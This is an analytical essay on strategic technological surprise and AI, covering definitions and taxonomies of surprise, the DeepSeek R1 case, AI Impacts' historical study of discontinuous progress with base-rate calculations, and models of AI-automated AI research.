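# Strategic surprise from AI: identifying unlikely, high-impact developments and preparing for them

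## What strategic surprise is and how it applies to AI

A strategic surprise is an event that catches decision-makers unprepared, overturns their planning assumptions and forces a major response. The idea comes from the study of war, and its standard examples are attacks, especially Pearl Harbor in 1941 and September 11, 2001. Technology can have the same effect without an attack. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an obvious candidate because governments, firms and the public already base plans on beliefs about what AI systems can do, who can build them and how fast they will improve. Some of those beliefs are probably wrong, but nobody knows which ones.

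### What makes a surprise strategic

*Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a National Academies study of the US Army's research programmes, describes surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. An organisation's expectations grow out of its norms, assumptions and past, so one that fixes its budgets years ahead and relies on repeatable procedures has more to lose when events depart from the plan. The study describes two stages of reaction, in which people first notice the event and slow down or freeze, then gather information and try to work out what has happened and how to proceed.

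William Inboden argues in the Atlantic Council's *The Challenge of Ascertaining a Strategic Surprise* (2017) that a surprise is strategic only if it erodes prevailing assumptions, undermines at least one existing policy and requires a meaningful response. Most surprises do not meet these criteria. Adama Barrow's victory over Yahya Jammeh in Gambia's presidential election, for example, surprised outside observers but was not strategic. A surprise can also become strategic some time after the event. The Tunisian protests of December 2010 caught Washington off guard, but they became strategic only a month later, when the uprisings reached Egypt. American policy in the region had relied on Egypt's president for three decades.

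*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, adapts this test to technology. It reserves the term "strategic technological surprise" for developments that unexpectedly "invalidate core planning assumptions, alter a strategic domain, and thereby require a major response". The person surprised must be responsible for policy in the area. They can count as surprised even if they were warned, provided the warning came too early, seemed improbable or was set aside for more immediate business. The development must deeply disrupt at least one domain. Unlike a military surprise, which someone has usually planned, a technological surprise can happen without anyone intending it.

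Under the last clause of the definition, a surprise is strategic only if it brings on a major response. Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that this lets policymakers partly decide which surprises are strategic. Taken literally, the clause implies a government could never be strategically surprised if it never responded to anything. It is better to ask whether the event warranted a major response (they also use the word "warranted"), whether or not it got one.

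### Kinds of technological surprise

A technology can catch people out long after its invention. Langan Riekhof and Lin distinguish six categories along its life.

| Category | What catches decision-makers unprepared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A discovery that overturns accepted science or opens a new field | Penicillin, a discovery of 1928 that doctors used widely in the 1940s |
| Timing | A technology that arrives earlier than expected | The first Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 |
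| Novel application | A new use for an existing technology | Hobby drones that scout and drop grenades in Ukraine |
| Diffusion | The speed or scale of adoption | Facebook, from college network to global news source in a decade |
| Long-term effects | Consequences that appear years later, perhaps in another field | The printing press; asbestos |
| Cascades | Several technologies or social changes acting together | The internet, once people had personal computers and smartphones |

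The Soviet atomic bomb is the clearest example of a surprise in timing. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build one and was estimating when it would do so. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which Langan Riekhof and Lin say was at least five years earlier than estimated. The test helped push the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. A smaller error would also have been a surprise in timing, because the failed assumption was about how much time remained.

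Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, was a different sort of shock. Americans knew that a satellite was possible, but they had not expected a country they thought of as backward to launch one first. Inboden adds that the launch also showed what Americans could not yet do. The US government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency the following February. None of the six categories quite covers a surprise about who develops a technology first. Langan Riekhof and Lin discuss Sputnik under an older, military heading, unexpected behaviour. This kind of surprise deserves a place in any scheme for AI, because much AI planning depends on a ranking of who is ahead.

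An earlier scheme from the US Defense Intelligence Agency has four types of surprise. It appears in *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, the National Academies' report on a 2009 symposium, and the Academies returned to it in 2026.

- **Breakthrough.** This is the rare, major advance in science or engineering. The 2026 committee's example is the stealth aircraft, which the United States began to develop in secret in the 1970s and used to decisive effect in the Gulf War of 1991. Even here the other side had a piece of the puzzle: the Americans built on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev.
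- **Revealed secret.** Another party has made progress out of sight. At the end of the Cold War the United States learned that the Soviet Union had gone on producing biological agents, more than 21 years after it had pledged to stop.
- **Faster than expected.** The 2009 report gives North Korea's nuclear programme as its example, and notes that technology transfer from abroad often explains the speed.
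- **New application.** This takes creativity more than technical expertise, as when the September 11 attackers used airliners as weapons.

Both schemes include breakthroughs, timing and new uses. The Hoover categories also cover what happens after a technology leaves the laboratory, which matters for anything that spreads as easily as software. However, they omit the revealed secret, as does the list from a second symposium, held in April 2010. That list, in the National Academies volume, can be reduced to breakthroughs, new uses and unexpectedly rapid progress. Leaving out revealed secrets would be a mistake for AI, because a company can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do.

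### Why governments miss what is coming

The best-known explanation comes from *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, who studied the American failure to foresee the Japanese attack of December 1941. She separated *signals*, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from *noise*, the much larger mass of evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. She found that the United States had signals, but they were scattered among several agencies. Some were lost among indications that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia, ordinary bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy rules kept the rest from being shared.

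Wohlstetter's warning about hindsight is less famous and at least as useful. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of writings by her and her husband Albert, quotes her observation that messages that later looked like clear notice of an air raid were ambiguous at the time, and that a good deal of evidence supported all the wrong interpretations. Collecting more information therefore adds noise along with signals, and finding the crucial clue in a file afterward does not show that anyone could have picked it out beforehand.

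Thomas Schelling, the strategist who wrote the book's foreword, traced the problem to an earlier stage, a "poverty of expectations" in which officials watch a few dangers because they are familiar, whether or not they are likely. In a passage in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he also described surprise in government as diffuse and bureaucratic, and noted that responsibility can be so vague that action gets lost.

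Michael Handel, who taught at the US Naval War College, applied the question to weapons. His article *Technological Surprise in War* (1987) opens with the remark that inventors don't know what soldiers want, and soldiers don't know what science could give them. One of his cases, which the National Academies committee retells, is chaff, the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar. The Germans understood the principle in the Second World War and had tested a similar device, but they stopped the programme for fear that the British would hear of it and develop a countermeasure. The British built chaff anyway and used it against them. Handel concluded that a government should assume its enemy knows as much as it does, because opposing sides tend to develop important weapons at about the same time.

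Handel also noticed that the riskier a move looks, the less the victim believes in it, which makes it less risky. Wirtz (2024) calls this Handel's risk paradox in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*. Israeli intelligence reportedly held a copy of the Hamas attack plan at least a year before October 7, 2023, but the military dismissed it as aspirational. That judgement rested on an accurate view of the military balance, but Israeli analysts had assessed only what Hamas could do against an alert army, not what it could do before the army arrived. The paradox applies well to a rival state with a secret AI programme, but poorly to a model that turns out to have an ability its makers never looked for, because no opponent chose a risky move.

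Scholars disagree about how far such surprises can be avoided. A thesis published on The Forge, an Australian defence website, sorts them into two schools. Orthodox writers hold that surprise is a permanent feature of international life. One of them, Richard Betts, stressed how often accurate warnings go unheeded. Revisionists, beginning with Ariel Levite, trace each surprise to particular, avoidable failures of intelligence or policy. The thesis notes that the schools are closer in practice, because most revisionists also write about mitigating surprise rather than ending it. The disagreement still matters for budgets, because the more avoidable surprise is, the more sense it makes to spend on monitoring and analysis rather than on the ability to withstand surprises.

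### Unlikely, unimagined, or known to the wrong people

"Nobody saw it coming" can describe quite different situations, and the remedy for one does little for another.

A development can surprise planners who knew of it but judged it unlikely. Pearl Harbor is one example, since American war games had simulated a Japanese carrier raid on Hawaii as early as 1924, according to the thesis on The Forge. The COVID-19 pandemic is another, as it followed years of warnings about a pandemic of some kind. In *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise*, written for the US Department of Defense, John and Stein (2010) think governments generally have less trouble envisioning surprising events than deciding which ones to act on, when there can be hundreds or thousands of candidates.

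A development may also be one that planners never considered. The thesis includes September 11 in this category because most policymakers had never assessed how likely such an attack was. The discovery of prions in 1982 is a scientific example. The dominant view was that infection required DNA or RNA, so the rules for food and blood safety did not cover an infectious agent with neither, and the authorities eventually had to change them. As Schelling put it, nobody can list the things that would surprise him. Better probability estimates do not help in such cases, because planners have not yet identified anything to estimate.

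The distinction between events leaders never imagined and events they dismissed is less clear than it looks. The thesis contrasts Washington's quick, calm reaction to Pearl Harbor with Stalin's paralysis after the German invasion of June 1941, and attributes the difference to how far each event was from what the leaders had in mind. But Stalin had considered the possibility of an invasion and rejected it, despite repeated warnings, some from his own spies. Firm enough disbelief seems to leave a leader as helpless as a failure to imagine the event.

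Specialists foresee other developments that decision-makers do not. The specialists have already imagined what could happen, and perhaps made estimates too, but no minister talks to them.

Popular labels tend to blur these distinctions. Nassim Taleb's "black swan" is an event outside normal expectations that has an extreme impact and seems explainable afterwards. Taleb stressed that the same event can be a black swan for one person and not for another, but people who use the phrase for almost any rare disaster overlook this. In futures studies, a "wild card" is a development that planners can name but consider improbable. Michele Wucker's "grey rhino" is a large and probable danger that people neglect.

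### DeepSeek R1

The most instructive AI case so far concerns a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips. They do not program its abilities one by one, so they find out what it can do largely by testing it. These tests, especially those for dangerous abilities, are called capability evaluations. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and score the results. Success shows that the model can do a task, but failure does not prove that it cannot, because better instructions or extra tools may bring out an ability that the test missed. The developer can therefore be late in learning what its model can do, and a ministry that hears of the results second-hand will learn even later.

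In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, launched a model called R1. Langan Riekhof and Lin treat the launch as a case study in strategic technological surprise. R1 shocked the US policy community, which had assumed that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale, but it did not shock most AI researchers. Signs of Chinese progress had been visible in scientific papers, patents and commercial activity as it happened. They argue that officials missed these signs because they did not talk often enough with the researchers in universities and companies who had a more accurate picture.

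The assumption about China rested on another assumption, that leading AI always depends on the best chips. US export controls had cut China's access to the most advanced chips, so outside observers had reasoned, roughly, that it could not keep up. Chinese engineers got round the obstacle with hardware-aware software, which programmers tailor closely to the chips they have. The technique was decades old but had fallen out of favour because computing power kept getting cheaper, so waiting for better hardware was usually easier than getting more out of existing hardware.

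This makes R1 a less pure example than it first appears. The officials did not know what specialists knew. But China watchers were specialists too, in another subject, and Langan Riekhof and Lin describe a failure of imagination among them because they did not consider that Chinese engineers might take a different route.

R1 can count as a surprise to Washington even though, by Langan Riekhof and Lin's account, the evidence was public and people who followed the field were not shocked. An inattentive government still has to discard its plans, and it needs to prepare for that whoever is at fault. One can object that calling R1 a surprise makes Washington's negligence look like bad luck. The objection is right about blame, and Langan Riekhof and Lin themselves complain that talk of failed warnings lets policymakers escape responsibility for their own inaction.

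Two other doubts seem more serious. First, Langan Riekhof and Lin's definition requires a major response. They can point to a new agency after Sputnik, but they name nothing comparable after R1, so the case meets the part of the definition about assumptions much more clearly than the part about consequences. The second doubt is Wohlstetter's problem of hindsight. It is quite plausible that the specialists knew beforehand, but people can also easily remember having expected something after it happens. To support their claims that researchers were not shocked and that the signs were there to see, Langan Riekhof and Lin cite articles from February and March 2025, after the launch. Forecasts from before January 2025 would be better evidence, as would a count of the papers and patents that pointed the other way.

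### Surprise depends on the observer

John and Stein cite the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's point that the same event can be a strategic surprise for one country or company and not for another. They add that the mere existence of a new technology rarely surprises armed forces. A new use of an old technology, or the unexpectedly early arrival of an anticipated one, surprises them more often.

AI can surprise people even when it improves steadily. Suppose some measured ability of AI systems doubles every six months at a constant rate. A researcher who checks it monthly sees a rise of about 12 percent each time, while a minister last briefed two years ago finds it sixteen times greater. A law based on the assumption that no AI system can do a certain task becomes obsolete the day one can, even if progress was gradual.

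Conversely, a technology can leap many years ahead of its past trend without affecting strategy, if nobody's plans depended on that trend. Researchers would call such a leap a discontinuity. Knowing how often these leaps have happened is still useful, because they give even an attentive government less time to notice and adjust.

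## How often past technologies jumped ahead of trend, and why

Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa and several other researchers for AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI was likely to improve smoothly or suddenly. They turned to the history of other technologies for at least a base rate, meaning how often leaps ahead of trend had happened in comparable past cases. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until April 2020) covers 38 trends, from the speed of messages across the Atlantic to deaths from syphilis. They found ten events that clearly put at least one of these measures more than a century ahead of its earlier course.

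### How the researchers measured a jump

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety candidates for discontinuous progress from readers and friends, questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for graphs with abrupt bends. They also offered between $50 and $500 for good examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They then looked for something to measure about each candidate, and their choice depended a good deal on what data they could find. In December 2019, they still had about fifty suggestions that they had not investigated or had not finished investigating.

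For each new record in a series, they decided whether earlier progress looked linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential (the same percentage added each year), and how far back to start counting. With a linear trend, the size of the discontinuity in years is

(new value − previous value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the previous value.

In a made-up example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation is the same but uses the logarithms of the values.

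*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span grew from 176 metres to 564, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken about 130 years at the old rate.

Because the formula subtracts the elapsed years, it gives a discontinuity of zero if a technology makes no progress for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in a single jump. Anyone who had planned on no further progress would still be badly surprised.

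A large discontinuity can also mean very little. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was measured as a 1,465-year discontinuity in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with. A researcher therefore judged whether each discontinuity clearly broke with an established trend, and labeled those that did "robust".

### What they found

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Together they had 88 such discontinuities, which came from only 63 distinct events, since one event can move several trends at once. Ten of the events caused discontinuities that were both large (at least 100 years) and robust.

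| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
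| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
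| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity. Such jumps accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend, and the rest came in smaller or less clear steps. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable. She would not be surprised if closer work changed her list of ten such jumps by one or two entries, but she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

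Discontinuities were more common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Only three trends were meant to measure something like overall value, including costs. The researchers found no discontinuities in those three, though the sample is very small and the data were poor. The difference is plausible because engineers can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. A large jump on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a technology has become much more useful.

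### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for the crossing because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in a modified bomber, they took about 16 hours and flew at roughly four times the speed of the best liner, so 16 years of progress in flight showed up in the record all at once.

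Grace tests this explanation by imagining that range had never been a problem. The Wright brothers' first aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Even six years overstates the lead, because it compares the aircraft's momentary top speed with the liner's average over thousands of miles.

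The intercontinental ballistic missile is a stricter case. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the lowest launch speed that will carry it a distance *R* is √(*gR*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The missile leaves the ground at 45 degrees, so its speed over the ground is √(*gR*/2). For 1,600 miles that is nearly 7,000 knots, in line with Grace's rough figure. The fastest aircraft crossing that AI Impacts lists for a military payload before the missile, from 1945, averaged 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic would beat the record more than twentyfold. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots. It cut the minimum time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about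 24 minutes.

Grace points out that a careful observer could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the speed a rocket would need to reach another continent could be calculated from physics. The observer would have had to follow rockets while their range was still too short for them to appear on a graph of past crossings, since extending the trend on that graph would not have helped. The 1919 flight was foreseeable in a similar way, and more easily, because the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize and several crews were preparing to compete for it.

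The same check works for other technologies. An analyst identifies what keeps a fast-improving new technology from competing (range, in both of these cases), estimates when it will overcome that limit, and works out how good it will be on the main measure by then.

### New physics

Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to roughly twice as powerful. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy from a given mass than any chemical reaction. By the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building one at enormous cost, and the United States then spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on the Manhattan Project.

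Nuclear explosions also had a threshold, because they need a critical mass of material. With less, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out, so nobody could have plotted a series of gradually stronger nuclear explosives beforehand. We cannot tell from one case how much each of these factors contributed.

A physicist who knew about fission could have worked out that a nuclear bomb, if it worked, would be far more powerful than any chemical one. Nobody could have learned this from a graph of past explosives. Predicting when the bomb would arrive was much harder. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) considers it plausible that nobody in 1945 knew how far both the American and the German programmes had got. Korzekwa also recounts that even Manhattan Project scientists gave widely varying estimates of the bomb's power, and that some expected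 it to fail completely.

High-temperature superconductors also came from a change in basic science, but this time there was a public warning. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. From 1911 the record for this temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. The following year a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, did so at over 90 kelvin.

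The 1986 discovery was only 26 years ahead of a rather uneven trend, and AI Impacts did not count it as robust. But the material was of a surprising kind, and its temperature was right at the supposed theoretical limit. Someone who knew the field had about a year to realise that the limit might not hold, although the temperatures alone showed a fairly modest improvement.

After the jump, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a government that has just been surprised should expect progress to stay faster for the next few years, and planning its response around the old rate would be a mistake.

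### Projects that depended on somebody's will

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, an apparent jump of 400 years of progress. Grace found no better explanation than that its designer, the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be a good idea. Its owners apparently never filled the holds, and after years of losses they sold the ship, which was later used to lay telegraph cable. On many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years, and the *Great Eastern* did not change shipping much. Rivals could hardly have missed the ship under construction, but they could not have predicted from the trend that someone was about to order it.

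The Paris Gun may be a similar case. The German army used it in the First World War to frighten Parisians by shelling the city from 75 miles away. Its shells climbed about 25 miles, but they carried little explosive and could not hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that a gun like this might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, an analyst trying to predict it would have had to study the state of artillery and also ask what someone with plenty of money and an unusual motive could already build.

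The timing of the first lasting telegraph link across the Atlantic also depended on willpower and money. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed within weeks, and the public lost confidence. Cyrus Field, the businessman behind the project, could not raise enough capital for another attempt until 1864, and the new cable snapped at sea in 1865.

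The cable that finally worked, in 1866, counts as a second discontinuity of more than a thousand years. But it performed only about as well as a good telegraph cable of its day, so its speed would not have astonished engineers. Korzekwa notes that a forecaster at the time would have done better to ask how soon somebody would pay for the next expedition than to extrapolate from two data points.

### Famous inventions with no clear jump

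Several inventions widely seen as revolutionary hardly show up in the data, and penicillin is the most surprising example. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis, one of its main early uses, and the steepest fall came slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked about as well for patients who took it. Penicillin was much less unpleasant to take, which probably mattered a great deal, but there are no good figures for that.

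Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removed seeds from cotton, was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in the amount one worker could clean in a day, but the trend is too noisy for the jump to count as robust. Two lesser-known gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like much bigger leaps, though that may only reflect missing records. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's gin, at about the same rate as after it.

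The two AI trends in the study were smooth as well. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 rating four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that made a famous advance in labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier results in the same contest. But those results went back just two years, so they are weak evidence of whether AlexNet departed from the trend.

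The printing press's effect shows more clearly in the growth rate of book production than in a sudden jump. AI Impacts did measure a jump in the number of books produced in Western Europe, but the finding is not robust, because the figures come only once every fifty or a hundred years and contain other jumps of similar size. AI Impacts also dates the press to 1492, about forty years too late, though this matters little with data this coarse. Book production had been doubling every 104 years before the press, and doubled every 43 years after it. A government watching only for sudden jumps would have missed this acceleration, which over a century meant growing about fivefold instead of roughly doubling.

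Korzekwa thinks the first version of a new technology is usually close to useless, but that improvement then often comes quickly. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic, for example, was slower than a fast sailing ship, and doctors lost their first penicillin patient because the early purification equipment yielded too little of the drug. The intensity of the brightest artificial light took about ten years to double before the laser was invented in 1960, and then doubled about every six months for more than 15 years.

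This would give an alert observer some time between the first demonstration and the first version that matters. The main exception is the nuclear bomb, because the Manhattan Project's engineers, working in wartime with scarce materials, solved most of the practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of his generalisations is mostly wrong. Another of them is that experts keep disagreeing about what will work until it is demonstrated. If that holds, disagreement among experts is no reason to think that an advance is far away.

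### Turning the record into a base rate

Suppose a planning office follows 20 independent trends for ten years, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity. That makes 200 chances of one in a thousand. The probability of at least one such jump is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18 percent. So a jump that is very unlikely in any particular trend is a realistic prospect somewhere on a long list.

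The figure could easily be too high. The researchers went looking for jumps and paid people to suggest them, and they regard their results as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Trends are also not independent of one another. Four of the ten events come from three closely related trends, all measuring speed across the Atlantic. If the office's 20 trends tend to jump together, the chance of at least one jump is lower, but the chance of several at once is higher.

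The 18 percent estimate could also be too low. Some of the series run back thousands of years, through periods with very poor records, which dilutes the rate. The 0.1 percent is an average of the rates for separate trends. When AI Impacts instead pooled the years of all the trends, so that the longest series weighed most, the rate of discontinuities was only about 0.02 percent a year, which would bring the office's 18 percent down to about 4 percent. On the other hand, trends that had at least one large, robust jump averaged 0.2 percent a year, which would raise it to 33 percent. Most of the discontinuities happened after 1800, though that may be partly because the records are better. The early centuries are probably a poor guide for a modern technology, but correcting for them does not correct for how the researchers picked the trends. The 18 percent is a reasonable starting point but should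 not carry much weight by itself.

### Weaknesses of the method

The size of a jump depends heavily on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but Grace found no clear sign that they were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The cost estimates are very uncertain. A general who had to destroy a city with one aircraft would have seen a discontinuity, while one with a fixed budget and unlimited aircraft might not have.

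The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to measure it. The warships that AI Impacts compared with the *Great Eastern* had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a definite date. Measured against that curve, the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead of trend rather than 400. Korzekwa explains that later records make the progress of steamships look linear, which would put the first transatlantic flight about 500 years ahead. In 1919 the same progress could have looked exponential, and a forecaster then would have been wrong by far less. Whether a jump counts as robust is also a personal judgement, and another researcher could well judge differently.

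Measuring jumps in years of progress also causes a problem for fast-moving technologies. If a measure doubles every hundred years, a large discontinuity, or a hundred years of progress at once, is only a doubling, but if it doubles every year, the same discontinuity is an improvement by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even a ten-year jump would then require a factor of about a thousand. Almost nothing could improve by 2¹⁰⁰ at once, so the absence of large discontinuities in a fast-moving field is much weaker evidence of smooth progress than it seems. Planners in such a field should use a shorter threshold, such as the time they need to respond. For example, if a law takes two years to pass, a two-year jump is already serious.

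The closest thing to an independent check is by Nuño Sempere, who had already examined ship sizes and voyages round the world in *Discontinuous Progress*. To avoid hand-picking cases, Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had undergone a "big" discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives about 4 in 50.

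His annual rates depend heavily on the starting date. The average wait for a big discontinuity was 1,055 years, a rate of about 0.1 percent a year, when counted from the first mention of each technology. It was 88 years, or about 1 percent a year, when he left out printing and counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The second rate applies only to technologies that had a discontinuity at some point. If only about a tenth of technologies ever have a large, robust one, the rate across all technologies falls to about 0.1 percent a year.

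The agreement with AI Impacts is encouraging, but it partly depends on Sempere's guess of one third. He relied on quick reading and his own judgement, and he admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies. A broad field is likely to contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare, so the rate for any one narrow technology would be lower.

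Another reader of Sempere's post raised a more basic objection, doubting that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is useful. He argued that a historian with enough archives and hindsight can make almost anything look gradual, and that it would be better to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to make decisions about it. Large ships may have developed smoothly in Europe, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not gone looking for smooth curves. For instance, he had classed radar as a discontinuity even though it improved through several versions during the Second World War, and it had certainly disrupted the German submarine fleet's plans.

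The reader's test is the right one for strategic surprise, but counting jumps by it requires knowing what people believed at the time, and records of beliefs are much scarcer than records of ship sizes.

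## Whether AI capabilities advance smoothly or in jumps

AI progress can be smooth relative to the computing power used but sudden in calendar time. Suppose each fixed gain in a model's ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last. A developer that builds up its computing power over five years will see gradual gains, while one that makes the same increase in six months will see those gains in quick succession. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety plans of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which depend on this distinction. The plans assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities will improve fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. They do not assume smooth progress from year to year, because AI may speed up the research itself.

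A developer knows its own inputs and can use them to plan, but a government mostly sees only how capabilities change over time. It could therefore be badly surprised even if capabilities advance roughly smoothly as inputs increase.

### AI systems that do AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, give the modern version of this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* As AI systems take over more AI research, they enlarge the research workforce, because a developer can run many copies of them. That workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. A developer can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas new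 chips depend on factories that take years to build. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if models reached expert level at today's running costs.

The main force on the other side is that ideas get harder to find. Economists describe the contest with a simple equation. If A is the quality of AI software and R is research effort, then

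dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β),

where θ is a constant, λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder each improvement is than the last. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so R is proportional to A, and the percentage growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

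Nobody knows r well. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ege Erdil and others of 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best. The estimates they cite for several other fields were above 1 but not statistically significant. Chan and colleagues prefer later estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

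Several constraints could slow or prevent such an explosion. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more regardless of the researchers' ability. Chan and colleagues concede that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion.

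The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Progress accelerates only if the returns on both are above 1.

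Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. That figure isn't a forecast, because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress. The acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

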